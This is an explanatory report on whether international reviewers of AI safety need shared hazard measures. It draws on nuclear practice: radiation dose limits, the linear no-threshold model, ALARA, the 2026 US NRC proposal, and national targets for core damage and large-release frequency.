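# Common hazard measures and the international safety review of AI

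## What a safety reviewer needs to measure against

In an international safety review, experts from several countries examine how a company or government elsewhere controls a hazardous technology. Nuclear power is the best-known case. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957, writes safety standards for reactors and organises reviews. According to its explainer *In nuclear safety and security, what is meant by a cliff edge effect?*, the agency's publications are the international benchmark for nuclear peer reviews. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for artificial intelligence, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants.

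Nuclear reviewers can measure safety against agreed numbers, such as limits on radiation dose and targets for how rarely an accident should damage a reactor's core. AI reviewers would have no such numbers, and their governments have not agreed on a single list of dangers. It is unclear whether experts from several countries can judge an AI developer's safety if they do not agree on what counts as dangerous.

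### Hazards, risks and kinds of rule

Safety engineers distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from risk, which combines the probability of that harm with its severity. For example, a tank of chlorine is a hazard even if it never leaks, and the risk depends on the valve, the staff and how many people live downwind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI companies could argue that their systems are safe, gives both definitions. They match the international standards that Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) follow in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

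In its glossary of safety and security terms, the IAEA also gives risk a mathematical form. An analyst lists the possible accident sequences, estimates the probability $p_i$ of each, multiplies it by a measure of the consequences $C_i$, and adds up the results:

$$R = \sum_i p_i C_i$$

The agency warns that summing sequences with very different consequences is controversial, since a frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe can yield the same product of likelihood and consequence. It also warns that likelihoods in security work are "very unlikely to be quantifiable", because they usually depend on people's decisions and not on random processes. This second warning matters a great deal for AI, because many of the harms that worry governments begin with someone choosing to misuse a model.

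Rules about risk can be binding limits or less strict targets. An operator must not exceed a limit, and the IAEA wants the word reserved for cases where, for example, a legal sanction follows. A target guides judgement, and an operator who misses it must justify the miss. The NRC's commissioners made this distinction when they told their staff to write into policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) reports both kinds of rule among nuclear regulators, and four countries whose regulators set no numerical risk criterion.

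A process standard specifies how an organisation must manage safety, but not how safe the result must be. An example is "Investigate every serious incident within a month." *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes how auditors could check whether AI developers follow such "procedural prescriptions" by reviewing their risk assessments, mitigation measures and emergency procedures. Auditors could also judge a company's safety culture, roughly the attitudes and habits that staff bring to safety. The precedent is again the IAEA, whose teams visit nuclear sites and review documents and procedures.

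Peer review is an assessment by experts from other countries or organisations, who can recommend changes but not compel them. The standard account is a study by Pagani for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). MandE NEWS's *Peer Review* reproduces a summary of it, which describes states systematically examining another state's performance to help it improve its policies, adopt best practices and comply with established standards and principles. Iannantuoni, Dietrich and Reinsberg class such reviews as "soft governance", in contrast to coercion.

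### The three parts of a common measure

A common, or shared, measure has three parts: a defined harm, an agreed way to measure it, and an acceptance value, which is the number or level that separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones. People tend to notice only the acceptance value because it appears in headlines and regulations. Any of the three can be missing while the other two are in place.

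A safety reviewer needs an agreed harm, a measurement procedure and an acceptance value. Suppose two inspectors visit a noisy bar with the same sound meter and the same decibel limit. If one wants to protect the staff's hearing and the other wants to protect the sleep of the family upstairs, one will measure behind the counter and the other in a bedroom. They will disagree about the bar, and recalibrating the meters won't help. If they agree to protect sleep and keep the same limit but have no shared procedure, one may measure the loudest moment with the window open while the other averages over the whole night with the window shut. If they agree on the harm and the procedure and both read 45 decibels, but nobody has fixed the acceptance value, one can pass the bar and the other can fail it without either making a mistake.

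Aviation has all three parts. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. Nobody can check the rule by waiting for failures and counting them, so the acceptance value is meaningful only to engineers who share a procedure for calculating the probability. Most of the work is in that procedure.

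### What AI developers have so far

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Each has also published a safety framework, which is a policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they trigger. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the three companies' frameworks and notes that all of them use such thresholds.

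The frameworks are based on the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, in which companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write that all the frontier companies adopted the commitments, but that each then set its thresholds ad hoc, with little justification.

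A capability threshold fits the three parts awkwardly. It resembles an acceptance value, but it is set on a scale of ability rather than harm. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a proxy for risk that often neglects circumstances outside the model, such as who the attackers are. A model that can write malicious software poses a different risk when only a hundred vetted researchers can use it than when it is on the open internet, although its ability is the same.

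### The case for agreeing on measures first

There is a serious argument that international review requires common measures, because until they exist, reviewers can visit and talk but cannot review.

To judge whether safeguards are adequate, a reviewer needs criteria to compare the results against. A visiting team might read in a test report that a model gave useful answers to 12 of 100 questions about growing a dangerous pathogen. The team could not tell whether 12 is alarming without knowing which questions matter, how the developer judged "useful", and what score should have stopped the release. According to Ziosi and colleagues, mature safety-critical industries avoid this problem by setting acceptability criteria beforehand. Peer review outside engineering follows a similar rule. The peer review guidelines from UNEG (2023), the network of evaluation offices in the United Nations system,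 include an agreed set of principles, standards and criteria against which reviewers should assess performance.

Developers often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold, and comparing two companies' thresholds is harder still. Anterola and colleagues describe how this can lead to a race to the bottom. A company whose trigger conditions are weaker or harder to check can release a model quickly or widely and still claim to honour commitments much like its competitors', which puts pressure on stricter companies to lower their standards. Anterola and colleagues propose "harmonization", meaning a common floor and a shared measurement procedure, with companies still free to set stricter thresholds.

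Reviewers also need to see how risk changes over time. Many developers assess marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds relative to a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. If the baseline moves, risk can build up unnoticed. For example, if each of ten releases raises the risk by 10%, the total reaches about 2.6 times its starting level, though each release can look like a small increase over the last.

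Reviewers also need an agreed measure for political reasons. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a World Internet Conference report with Chinese and British co-leads, describes a fragmented system in which countries' priorities differ and some use export controls to seek strategic advantage. If a Chinese expert in an American laboratory, or an American expert in a Chinese one, concludes that the safeguards are too weak, the company will ask what standard the expert used. The expert can cite more than personal judgement if both governments accepted a value before the visit. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, argues that an international AI inspectorate would need nearly all parties to trust it as a neutral finder of facts.

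These arguments are not equally strong. Comparison and tracking do seem to need a shared procedure, since readings on different scales cannot be compared directly. The argument about adequacy proves less than it appears to, because even without an acceptance value, a competent visitor can recognise a gross failure, such as a company that has run no tests or one where nobody has the authority to stop a release. Brundage looks for credibility in rigorous processes, professional norms and a highly international staff, none of which requires a number.

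### The case for starting with shared questions

The rival view is that reviewers need only share a set of questions: what could go wrong with this model, how the developer would find out, who can halt a release, and whether anyone ever has. Experts from countries with quite different ideas of danger can put these questions to a developer, compare the answers with what they have seen elsewhere, and recommend improvements. On this view, reviewers can develop common measures later, once enough visits have taught them which evidence is informative and which practices prove reliable.

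Experience with peer review in other fields lends this some support. Conzelmann (2023), in *Peer reviews*, describes OECD reviews as building on peer learning, mutual transparency and the search for best practices. These reviews aim to align countries with international standards, but they can work through benchmarking and collective learning as well as pressure to comply. In a joint paper on AI, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024) name nuclear safety as their common goal and acknowledge that their frameworks and regulatory philosophies may differ. Even the UNEG guidelines, under which reviewers are meant to agree on principles, standards and criteria, can support either view, because a criterion can be a process standard.

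Requiring common measures before international review begins could also delay the measures themselves. When Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common floor for biological risk, they found the public evidence too thin to support a number. International review of that risk would then have to wait for better evidence, even though reviewers with access to developers' internal results would be among the people best placed to improve it.

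The weak point is the step from learning about developers to agreeing on a common measure. Review teams may visit ten developers and write well-informed reports that nobody can combine, because each team recorded different things. Shared questions produce a common measure only if somebody makes the answers comparable, which already requires the reviewers to negotiate a measurement procedure.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a common measure as a single thing that reviewers either have or lack. One can consistently hold that reviewers must agree on the harm before they start, but can work out the procedure as they go and leave the acceptance value to governments for years. Whether that order works in practice is partly a historical question, which is why so many writers on AI look to nuclear power.

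### The nuclear comparison and its critics

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Many concern weapons, arms races and treaties. A newer, smaller group covers the regulation of civilian nuclear power, often alongside aviation, medicines and finance. Hatz finds this group fairly optimistic that regulators can adapt proven methods.

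Only some of the recommendations in that group require agreed risk thresholds, so they fall on both sides of the dispute over measures. Some authors want developers to practise "affirmative safety", which means showing that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. Others recommend a strong safety culture, a single external oversight body or an incident reporting system, and a government could set up any of these without first deciding how much risk is too much. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) gives a similarly mixed list of IAEA functions that could carry over to AI: setting safety standards, inspecting, maintaining an emergency response system and sharing information.

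Critics reply that the technologies are too different. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) contrast the known, quantifiable danger of nuclear weapons with AI risks that they considered largely hypothetical at the time. They add that nuclear materials leave measurable traces, whereas AI is general-purpose software that spreads easily. As models for AI governance, they prefer the US Food and Drug Administration, which controls the release of new medicines, and the international panel that assesses climate science. Their point about traces applies to finding hidden weapons programmes but matters little for reactor safety reviews, where the operator has invited the reviewers. AI's generality is a stronger objection. Engineers can list the ways a power reactor might release radiation because it does one job at one site, but nobody can write a comparable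 list for a model that millions of people use in ways its developer never planned.

Another difficulty, according to Wasil, is that founding the IAEA required agreement that the problem was credible and on how to define it, while experts still debate whether, when and how the gravest AI threats would unfold. Hatz answers critics in general terms, arguing that a comparison can be useful without supplying a template and that it is worth learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Backovsky and Bryson, in CIRSD's journal *Horizons* (2023), also defend the nuclear model but note where the parallel ends.

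How far reactor reviewers have an agreed measure is a factual question, and the best candidate is the limit on radiation dose. People in this debate often assume that reactor reviewers have one and ask only whether AI could acquire one.

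## Radiation dose limits and the dispute over the science behind them

Radiation dose is the closest thing nuclear safety has to a complete common measure. The harm is mainly cancer, specialists calculate the dose by a published procedure, and governments agree on most of the acceptance values. Both the procedure and the values come largely from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent organisation of specialists that publishes recommendations but cannot enforce them.

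### From absorbed energy to effective dose

Radiation damages tissue by depositing energy in it, so the calculation starts with the absorbed dose, the energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. One gray (Gy) is one joule per kilogram. Without treatment, a whole-body dose of 4 Gy kills about half of the people who receive it, though it warms them by only about a thousandth of a degree.

Absorbed dose is a poor guide to cancer risk because some kinds of radiation do more damage per joule than others. Alpha particles, which are heavy and stop within a few cells, are much worse than X-rays. The ICRP therefore multiplies the absorbed dose $D_{T,R}$ that each type of radiation $R$ delivers to an organ $T$ by a radiation weighting factor $w_R$. The factor is 1 for X-rays and gamma rays and 20 for alpha particles. The sum is the organ's equivalent dose, in sieverts:

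$$H_T = \sum_R w_R D_{T,R}$$

Organs also differ in how readily radiation causes cancer in them and in how much harm that cancer does. The ICRP gives each organ a tissue weighting factor $w_T$, and the factors for the whole body add up to 1. In its 2007 recommendations the lungs have a factor of 0.12, the thyroid 0.04 and the skin 0.01. Effective dose is the weighted sum over all the organs:

$$E = \sum_T w_T H_T$$

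Suppose a worker breathes in dust that emits alpha particles, and the lungs absorb 10 mGy. Multiplying by 20 gives an equivalent dose of 200 mSv to the lungs, and multiplying that by 0.12 gives an effective dose of 24 mSv. The estimated long-term harm is about the same as if the whole body had received 24 mSv evenly. The same 10 mGy to the lungs from X-rays would give an effective dose of 1.2 mSv.

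Nobody can measure effective dose directly. A badge on a worker's chest records radiation from outside the body but misses alpha particles inside the lungs. For inhaled dust, specialists estimate the intake from air or urine samples, then apply models of how the substance moves through the body. Two laboratories will get the same answer only if they use the same models, so the ICRP publishes tables of them.

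### How a limit reaches national law

The ICRP introduced effective dose in 1977. In the United States, the NRC adopted it, with some exceptions, in 1991. By then the ICRP was already lowering its recommended limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year.

The IAEA wrote the new values into its Basic Safety Standards in 1996 and kept them in the 2014 edition. Those standards do not generally bind governments, which have to pass their own laws. A European directive, also from 1996, gave member states until May 2000 to do so. The new values therefore took about ten years to go from a recommendation to national law in Europe.

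The United States has not adopted the lower average after 35 years. The NRC declined it in 1991, citing its regulatory experience. Its staff took up the question again in 2002, but in 2012 the commissioners refused to let them prepare the case for a lower worker limit. The commissioners also refused to give up the rem, the older American unit, which equals 10 mSv. A consultation in 2014 drew 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters, most of them against a revision, and the agency abandoned the project in 2016. The NRC acted much faster on the limit for the public, including the ICRP's new advice from 1985 in its 1991 rule.

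| Limit on effective dose | ICRP and IAEA | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Workers, averaged over five years | 20 mSv a year | No separate limit |
| Workers, any single year | 50 mSv | 50 mSv |
| Members of the public | 1 mSv a year | 1 mSv a year |

A worker who receives 30 mSv every year is well within the American limit. Over five years, however, the worker receives 150 mSv, which exceeds the international limit of 100 mSv for that period. An American inspector would therefore pass the employer and an inspector applying the IAEA standard would not, even if they agreed on every reading. The two standards define and measure the harm in the same way, and differ only in how large a dose they allow.

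The difference affects few workers, since American workers rarely approach even small fractions of the limits, according to the NRC. But it shows that setting a limit requires a judgment about acceptable risk as well as science. In 1991 the agency chose its worker limit so that the risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation. Scientists can estimate the cancer risk, but that estimate doesn't settle whether radiation workers should face the same danger as other workers, or less. Two countries can therefore accept the same science and set different limits.

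### The linear no-threshold model

Some radiation injuries, such as skin burns, occur only above a certain dose, so regulators can prevent them by setting a limit below that threshold. For cancer, regulators assume that no threshold exists. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, the added cancer risk is proportional to the dose, however small, so halving the dose halves the added risk without eliminating it.

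The NRC uses a coefficient of 5 extra fatal cancers per 10,000 people for each 10 mSv they receive. By that estimate, a person who received the public limit of 1 mSv every year for 70 years, or 70 mSv in total, would have a lifetime risk of dying from cancer 0.35 percentage points above the baseline of about 20%.

The evidence for the straight line comes largely from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Among them, illness and deaths from solid cancers rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 mGy. Below that, the ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect. If 10,000 people each received 10 mSv, the model would predict 5 extra cancer deaths on top of about 2,000 from other causes. A total of that size typically varies by about 40 through chance alone, so a study of this group would almost certainly fail to detect the extra 5.

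Cells repair damaged DNA, and some scientists argue that they can fully repair the damage from small doses of radiation. Others defend hormesis, the idea that a little radiation is good for people. In 2015 petitioners who held this view asked the NRC to double the worker limit to 100 mSv and raise the public limit to match. The NRC refused in 2021, finding no compelling evidence for hormesis.

Newer research has, if anything, supported the linear no-threshold model. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) describes two large, continuing studies of radiation workers whose results so far support a linear relation between dose and risk for some cancers, even at low doses. A 2020 analysis cited by the NRC concluded that if a threshold exists, it is no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of what an American worker may receive in a year. So even if the model is wrong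 near zero, that might not justify a higher limit for workers.

### As low as reasonably achievable

If every dose carries some risk, no limit can separate safe doses from unsafe ones. An operator who keeps everyone at 49 mSv has obeyed the American limit but may have left cheap protection unused. The principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, therefore requires operators to keep reducing doses below the limit for as long as that is worth the effort, taking economic and social factors into account.

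One way to decide whether a protective measure is worthwhile is to put a monetary value on the dose it avoids. The NRC values each person-rem avoided at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. A person-rem is 10 mSv to one person, or the same total spread over several people. If a lead screen would spare ten workers 2 mSv each, it avoids 2 person-rem, and the operator can justify spending up to $10,400 on it. American operators' own benchmarks vary widely and are generally well above the NRC's figure.

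Unlike a dose limit, ALARA is largely a process standard. When the NRC rejected the 2015 petitions, it explained that compliance depended on whether an operator had taken reasonable steps to track and reduce exposure, not on whether doses had reached an absolute minimum. ALARA works alongside the common measure, and inspectors need more judgement to apply it than to compare a dose with 50 mSv.

### The American proposal of 2026

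In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both LNT and ALARA and to consider fixed limits instead. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the order said both lacked a "sound scientific basis" and objected that they made nuclear plants protect people against radiation below natural levels. This objection has some basis, since the public limit is 1 mSv a year and the average person worldwide receives about 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources.

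The NRC announced its proposal on 1 July 2026. It kept the straight-line model, calling it the most appropriate one available, and found no scientific support for a "go/no-go" system in which any dose under a fixed limit counts as harmless. It proposed removing ALARA but keeping the dose limits of 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public.

The agency wants to replace it with a "graded approach", in which specific doses trigger specific actions. For example, an employer must train any worker expected to receive more than 1 mSv a year, and must individually monitor the dose of any worker expected to receive more than 5 mSv. Both requirements already exist. Operators could still use the $5,200 figure to decide whether further protection was reasonable.

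The main argument for the change is that operators and inspectors have come to treat "reasonably achievable" as "achievable". The NRC believes that people have pursued dose reductions without a sensible stopping point, at a cost out of proportion to the benefit, and that the duty is so vague that inspectors can enforce it inconsistently. Zhang reports that the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, had made much the same complaint. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that he did not expect major changes at existing large reactors but that clearer rules could help developers of small new ones move faster (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*).

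Critics doubt both the reasons for the change and its benefits. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said in a press release cited by Zhang that the change had no technical or practical basis. The Environmental Protection Network (2026), a group of former US Environmental Protection Agency staff, called the revisions "deeply flawed" in *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* and wanted the NRC to redo or abandon them.

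Two health physicists who spoke to Nuclear News had mixed views. Amir Bahadori agreed that people had consistently misinterpreted ALARA, but he thought the expected savings, about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, were so small that they could disappear if workers demanded more pay for higher doses. Nicole Martinez, a member of the ICRP, favoured the graded approach, but she wanted individual monitoring to begin at 1 mSv instead of 5 mSv and was not convinced that the new rules would be any less subjective.

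Martinez's more serious objection is to the exceptions. The proposal would let an employer plan for a worker to receive up to 100 mSv in one year if the worker had enough unused allowance from the current year and the previous four. American rules already permit such doses in exceptional circumstances, but the paperwork is heavy and the NRC has no report of anyone using the provision. The new route would be easier, and it would widen the gap with the rest of the world, because 100 mSv is twice the international limit for a single year and equals the limit for five years. Martinez did not see how the agency could extend the annual limit without considering a worker's lifetime dose.

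The public limit would also become easier to exceed, although the general limits would not change. Operators can currently ask to expose members of the public to as much as 5 mSv a year. The proposal would remove that ceiling and leave the NRC to judge each request. The agency would also raise a separate constraint on radioactive releases from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. It estimates that 70 years at the higher level would cause about 0.09 fatal cancers per 100 people, compared with 0.04 at the lower level.

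Keeping LNT while abandoning ALARA also creates some tension. The NRC now maintains that reducing public doses below the limit is unnecessary for health in itself and serves to keep a margin below the limit. Under LNT, however, added risk is proportional to dose, so 10,000 people at 0.9 mSv face nine times the added risk of 10,000 people at 0.1 mSv. A regulator can reasonably decide that both risks are too small to spend money on, but that is a judgement about cost, and it doesn't follow from LNT that the two groups are equally safe.

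The outcome matters to other governments because the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty the United States has joined, includes the ALARA principle, as do the IAEA standards that international reviewers use. The NRC argues that its graded approach satisfies both the treaty and the standards without using the name ALARA.

The proposal was still pending in late August 2026, when American public radio reported on it in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026). The president's order had set a 23 November deadline for final rules. By 1 September, however, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed publication of the final radiation rule for 17 February 2027.

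### Why the number has survived

The American dispute is about what a small dose does to people, and resolving it would not change the measured dose. A physicist who thinks 10 mSv is harmless and one who thinks it will kill one person in 2,000 can read the same dose from a badge. Both can also work under a limit of 50 mSv, even if the first considers it overcautious and the second considers the risk it allows tolerable. A regulator can therefore check whether an employer has complied without settling their argument.

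This works only if people in different places can measure the quantity in the same way, which is not yet true of tests of AI models. It is only partly true of radiation dose. American worker rules still mostly use the ICRP's methods from 1977, and some requirements for reactor releases use methods from its first publication, in 1959. The choice of method can change the result considerably. The example of alpha particles in the lungs gives 24 mSv with either the 1977 or the 2007 factors, but 10 mGy of gamma rays to the ovaries or testes counts as 2.5 mSv under the older factors and 0.8 mSv under the newer ones. Scientific revisions therefore affect the measured dose by changing the weights.

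The differences are manageable because the absorbed dose is a physical quantity and the weights applied to it are public, so anyone who has kept the organ doses can recalculate the result. The ICRP even advises adding a worker's older and newer effective doses without correcting for the change in its weights. It accepts a little inconsistency to keep the worker's lifetime record usable.

Other factors besides measurement probably help explain why the limits have lasted. They rarely constrain anyone, so industry has had less reason to fight them than to fight ALARA, and opponents of LNT have not produced a replacement that regulators accept. Political pressure could still change the limits. In 2025 the Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, recommended higher limits for both workers and the public, according to Nuclear News. The American case shows that a shared number can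 survive a long dispute about the science behind it, but it is weaker evidence that good measurement alone is enough to preserve such a number.

Dose limits are also narrow in scope, mainly governing exposure that operators can plan for and record. A plant could keep every worker below 20 mSv a year for 30 years and still have a cooling system that would fail in an earthquake, and its dose records would not show the danger.

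## Core damage frequency and how far countries agree on it

Core damage frequency (CDF) is the calculated number of accidents per year of operation that would damage a reactor's core, which holds the nuclear fuel. It measures a danger that dose records do not. Fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, so it can overheat and melt if cooling fails for long enough. Such accidents are too rare for an operator to measure their frequency at one plant, so engineers estimate it by probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which calculates the probability of a rare accident from more common failures.

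### How engineers calculate the frequency

A PSA starts with initiating events, which are disturbances that could begin an accident, such as a burst pipe or the loss of the outside electricity that runs the pumps. Analysts estimate how often each would happen, using operating records where they can. For each event they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety function could work or fail. The tree for a loss of outside power might branch first on whether the reactor shuts down, then on whether the emergency diesel generators start, and then on whether the pumps keep cooling the core. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence that ends with the core either intact or damaged.

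Safety systems fail so rarely that analysts often cannot estimate the branch probabilities from records. They therefore use a fault tree, which breaks a system's failure down into combinations of component failures. Suppose a plant has two diesel generators, either of which can run the pumps, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 attempts. If contaminated fuel also stops both generators once in 1,000 attempts, which engineers call a common cause failure, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000, almost all of it from the shared fuel.

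CDF is the sum, over all initiating events, of the frequency of the event $f_i$ times the probability $P_i$ that safety functions then fail and the core is damaged:

$$\text{CDF} = \sum_i f_i P_i$$

The IAEA's *The German Risk Study* shows how different the two factors can be. It estimated that a reactor would lose its main feedwater, which carries heat away from the core in normal operation, 0.8 times a year. The probability that a core melt would follow was only 4 in a million, so this event contributed about 3 × 10⁻⁶ core melts a year. Disturbances in which the reactor fails to shut down were far rarer, at about one in 30,000 years, but 3% of them would end in a core melt, so they contributed about 1 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

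Real models are enormous. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, describe the one for Leibstadt in Switzerland, which has more than 200 initiating events, 4,260 fault trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation. An invented plant with only three initiating events is enough to show the arithmetic:

| Initiating event | Times a year | Probability that safety functions then fail | Core damage accidents a year |
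|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Small pipe break | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unplanned shutdown | 1 | 0.000002 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

This plant would damage its core about once in 77,000 years of operation. Whether that is good enough depends on the country.

### The same plant in different countries

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's risk assessment group surveys its members' safety criteria about every five years. Gordon and colleagues summarise the latest round, which draws on more than twenty national organisations. In the survey, "objective" means a target. The table compares the invented plant, treated as already operating, with some of the survey's values. All values are per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year.

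| Country | Acceptance value for CDF | Status | Plant at 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan | 10⁻⁴ | Target | Meets it |
| Hungary | 10⁻⁴ | Limit | Within it |
| Switzerland | 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ | Limit and target | Within the limit, misses the target |
| Finland | 10⁻⁵ | Target | Misses it by 30% |
| Mexico | 10⁻⁵ | Limit | Exceeds it by 30% |
| Netherlands | 10⁻⁶ | Limit | 13 times the limit |
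| Belgium, Germany, Spain, Sweden | None set by the regulator | | No verdict |

Swedish operators must set and justify their own criteria, which range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴. The invented plant would meet the most lenient of these and narrowly miss the strictest.

Gordon and colleagues nevertheless see "strong convergence" in practice, around 10⁻⁵ for core damage. This fairly describes new reactors, for which Canada, China, Finland, France, Hungary, Poland and South Korea all use 10⁻⁵, though some treat it as a limit and others as a target. For existing plants, the regulators' values differ by a factor of 100. By comparison, the American and international limits on a worker's average yearly radiation dose differ by a factor of 2.5.

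Switzerland also specifies what must happen when a plant misses a value. According to Proske's *Safety Targets for Probabilistic Safety Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plants*, a CDF above 10⁻⁴ requires immediate measures and one above 10⁻⁵ requires measures "if appropriate". The Swiss rules also call for such measures when a single initiating event contributes more than 60% of the CDF and more than 6 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The invented plant would trigger this rule as well, because loss of power accounts for 77% of its CDF.

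Holmberg and Knochenhauer (2009), in *Challenges in the Application of Probabilistic Safety Goals for Nuclear Power Plants*, found that most countries used their safety goal values as targets or indicators rather than strict limits, mainly because the calculation contains so many uncertainties that an operator can hardly prove compliance. They saw no strong momentum towards harmonising the values, although regulators were under pressure to compare them because of applications to build the same reactor designs in several countries.

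### Where the targets came from

The American target comes from the NRC's 1986 decision that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risks of death its neighbours already faced. MDEP's *The Structure and Application of High Level Safety Goals* (2011), a review by a group of nuclear regulators, explains how the agency turned this into numbers. For people within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should stay below 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, 0.1% of an ordinary accident risk of about 1 in 2,000. For people within ten miles, the added risk of fatal cancer should stay below 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, 0.1% of an existing fatal cancer risk of about 1 in 500. Both baselines date from the early 1980s.

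To check a plant against these goals directly, an analyst has to model how radiation would travel from the damaged core to the people it might kill. The NRC therefore adopted two simpler substitutes, a CDF of 10⁻⁴ and a large-release frequency of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Proske traces the CDF figure to a 1982 NRC document, four years before the agency settled its policy.

The IAEA's figures come from its International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the agency's head. In 1988, the panel proposed a CDF below 10⁻⁴ for existing plants. The revised version, *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), kept that target and gave 10⁻⁵ as an achievable goal for future plants. The panel also expected that measures to contain an accident could make large releases at least ten times rarer than core damage.

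These figures are the closest thing to a world standard for CDF, but they have little formal authority. According to the foreword to the 1999 report, the IAEA did not ask member states to comment on the draft, its board of governors had not adopted the report, and the report was not an IAEA safety standard. Governments that use 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ have chosen to follow expert advice. This agreement is weaker than the one on radiation dose limits, which the IAEA wrote into its standards.

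Holmberg and Knochenhauer add that the international values are based on experience with PSA itself. Engineers regarded 10⁻⁵ as a target that a well-designed plant could reach. The number is therefore practical, but it partly reflects what engineers believed they had already achieved. The history only partly supports what the public might reasonably assume, that the target was set by first asking how much risk people would accept. According to MDEP, western Europe's regulators agreed on qualitative aims and left out numerical targets when they drafted common safety objectives for new reactors in 2010. The regulators warned that national figures could be based on different methods and terms.

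### When a release counts as large

Core damage need not harm anyone outside the plant. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, much of the core melted, but the containment building held back most of the radioactive material. Chernobyl had no comparable building, and the accident there contaminated large parts of Europe. Regulators therefore also use the frequency of large releases. A Level 1 PSA calculates CDF, a Level 2 PSA then estimates what escapes from the building, and a Level 3 PSA estimates the effects on people and the environment.

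The typical target for large releases from new plants is 10⁻⁶ a year, but countries define "large" differently. In Finland and Japan it means more than 100 terabecquerels (100 trillion radioactive decays a second) of caesium-137, which can make land uninhabitable for decades. Canada uses the same amount but also counts any release that would force people to relocate for a long time. Czech operators count releases of more than 1% of the core's caesium-137 within ten hours of fuel damage. Hungary defines a large release without a numerical threshold, and France refers to "unacceptable consequences" without defining them.

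A fairly small power reactor might produce 1,800 megawatts of heat and hold about 100,000 TBq of caesium-137 in its core. A 500 TBq release would be five times the Finnish threshold but only half the Czech one, so a Czech analyst would leave it out of the total. The Czech definition would also exclude a 2,000 TBq release that began a day after the fuel was damaged. A frequency of 10⁻⁶ could therefore mean quite different risks at a Czech plant and a Finnish one. Finland and Japan share a definition but accept different frequencies, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ respectively.

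Britain uses neither of the survey's two metrics and instead sets targets for doses and deaths. Each target has a basic safety level, which a new facility should at least meet, and a much stricter basic safety objective. Once risks are below the objective, the regulator will generally not spend its own time seeking further reductions. For the risk that an accident kills a given person off the site, the level is 10⁻⁴ a year and the objective is 10⁻⁶ a year. For an accident that kills 100 or more people, they are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷ a year. For doses, the permitted frequency falls as the dose rises. Accidents that would give someone off the site 1 to 10 mSv, for example, should happen less than once in 10 years to meet the level and less than once in 1,000 years to meet the objective.

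Between the two values, the operator has to keep reducing risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That duty continues below the objective, even though the regulator has moved on to other matters. The level is not usually a legal limit, except for radiation doses in normal operation. A British regulator could not judge the invented plant from its CDF alone, because 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ does not show who would be exposed.

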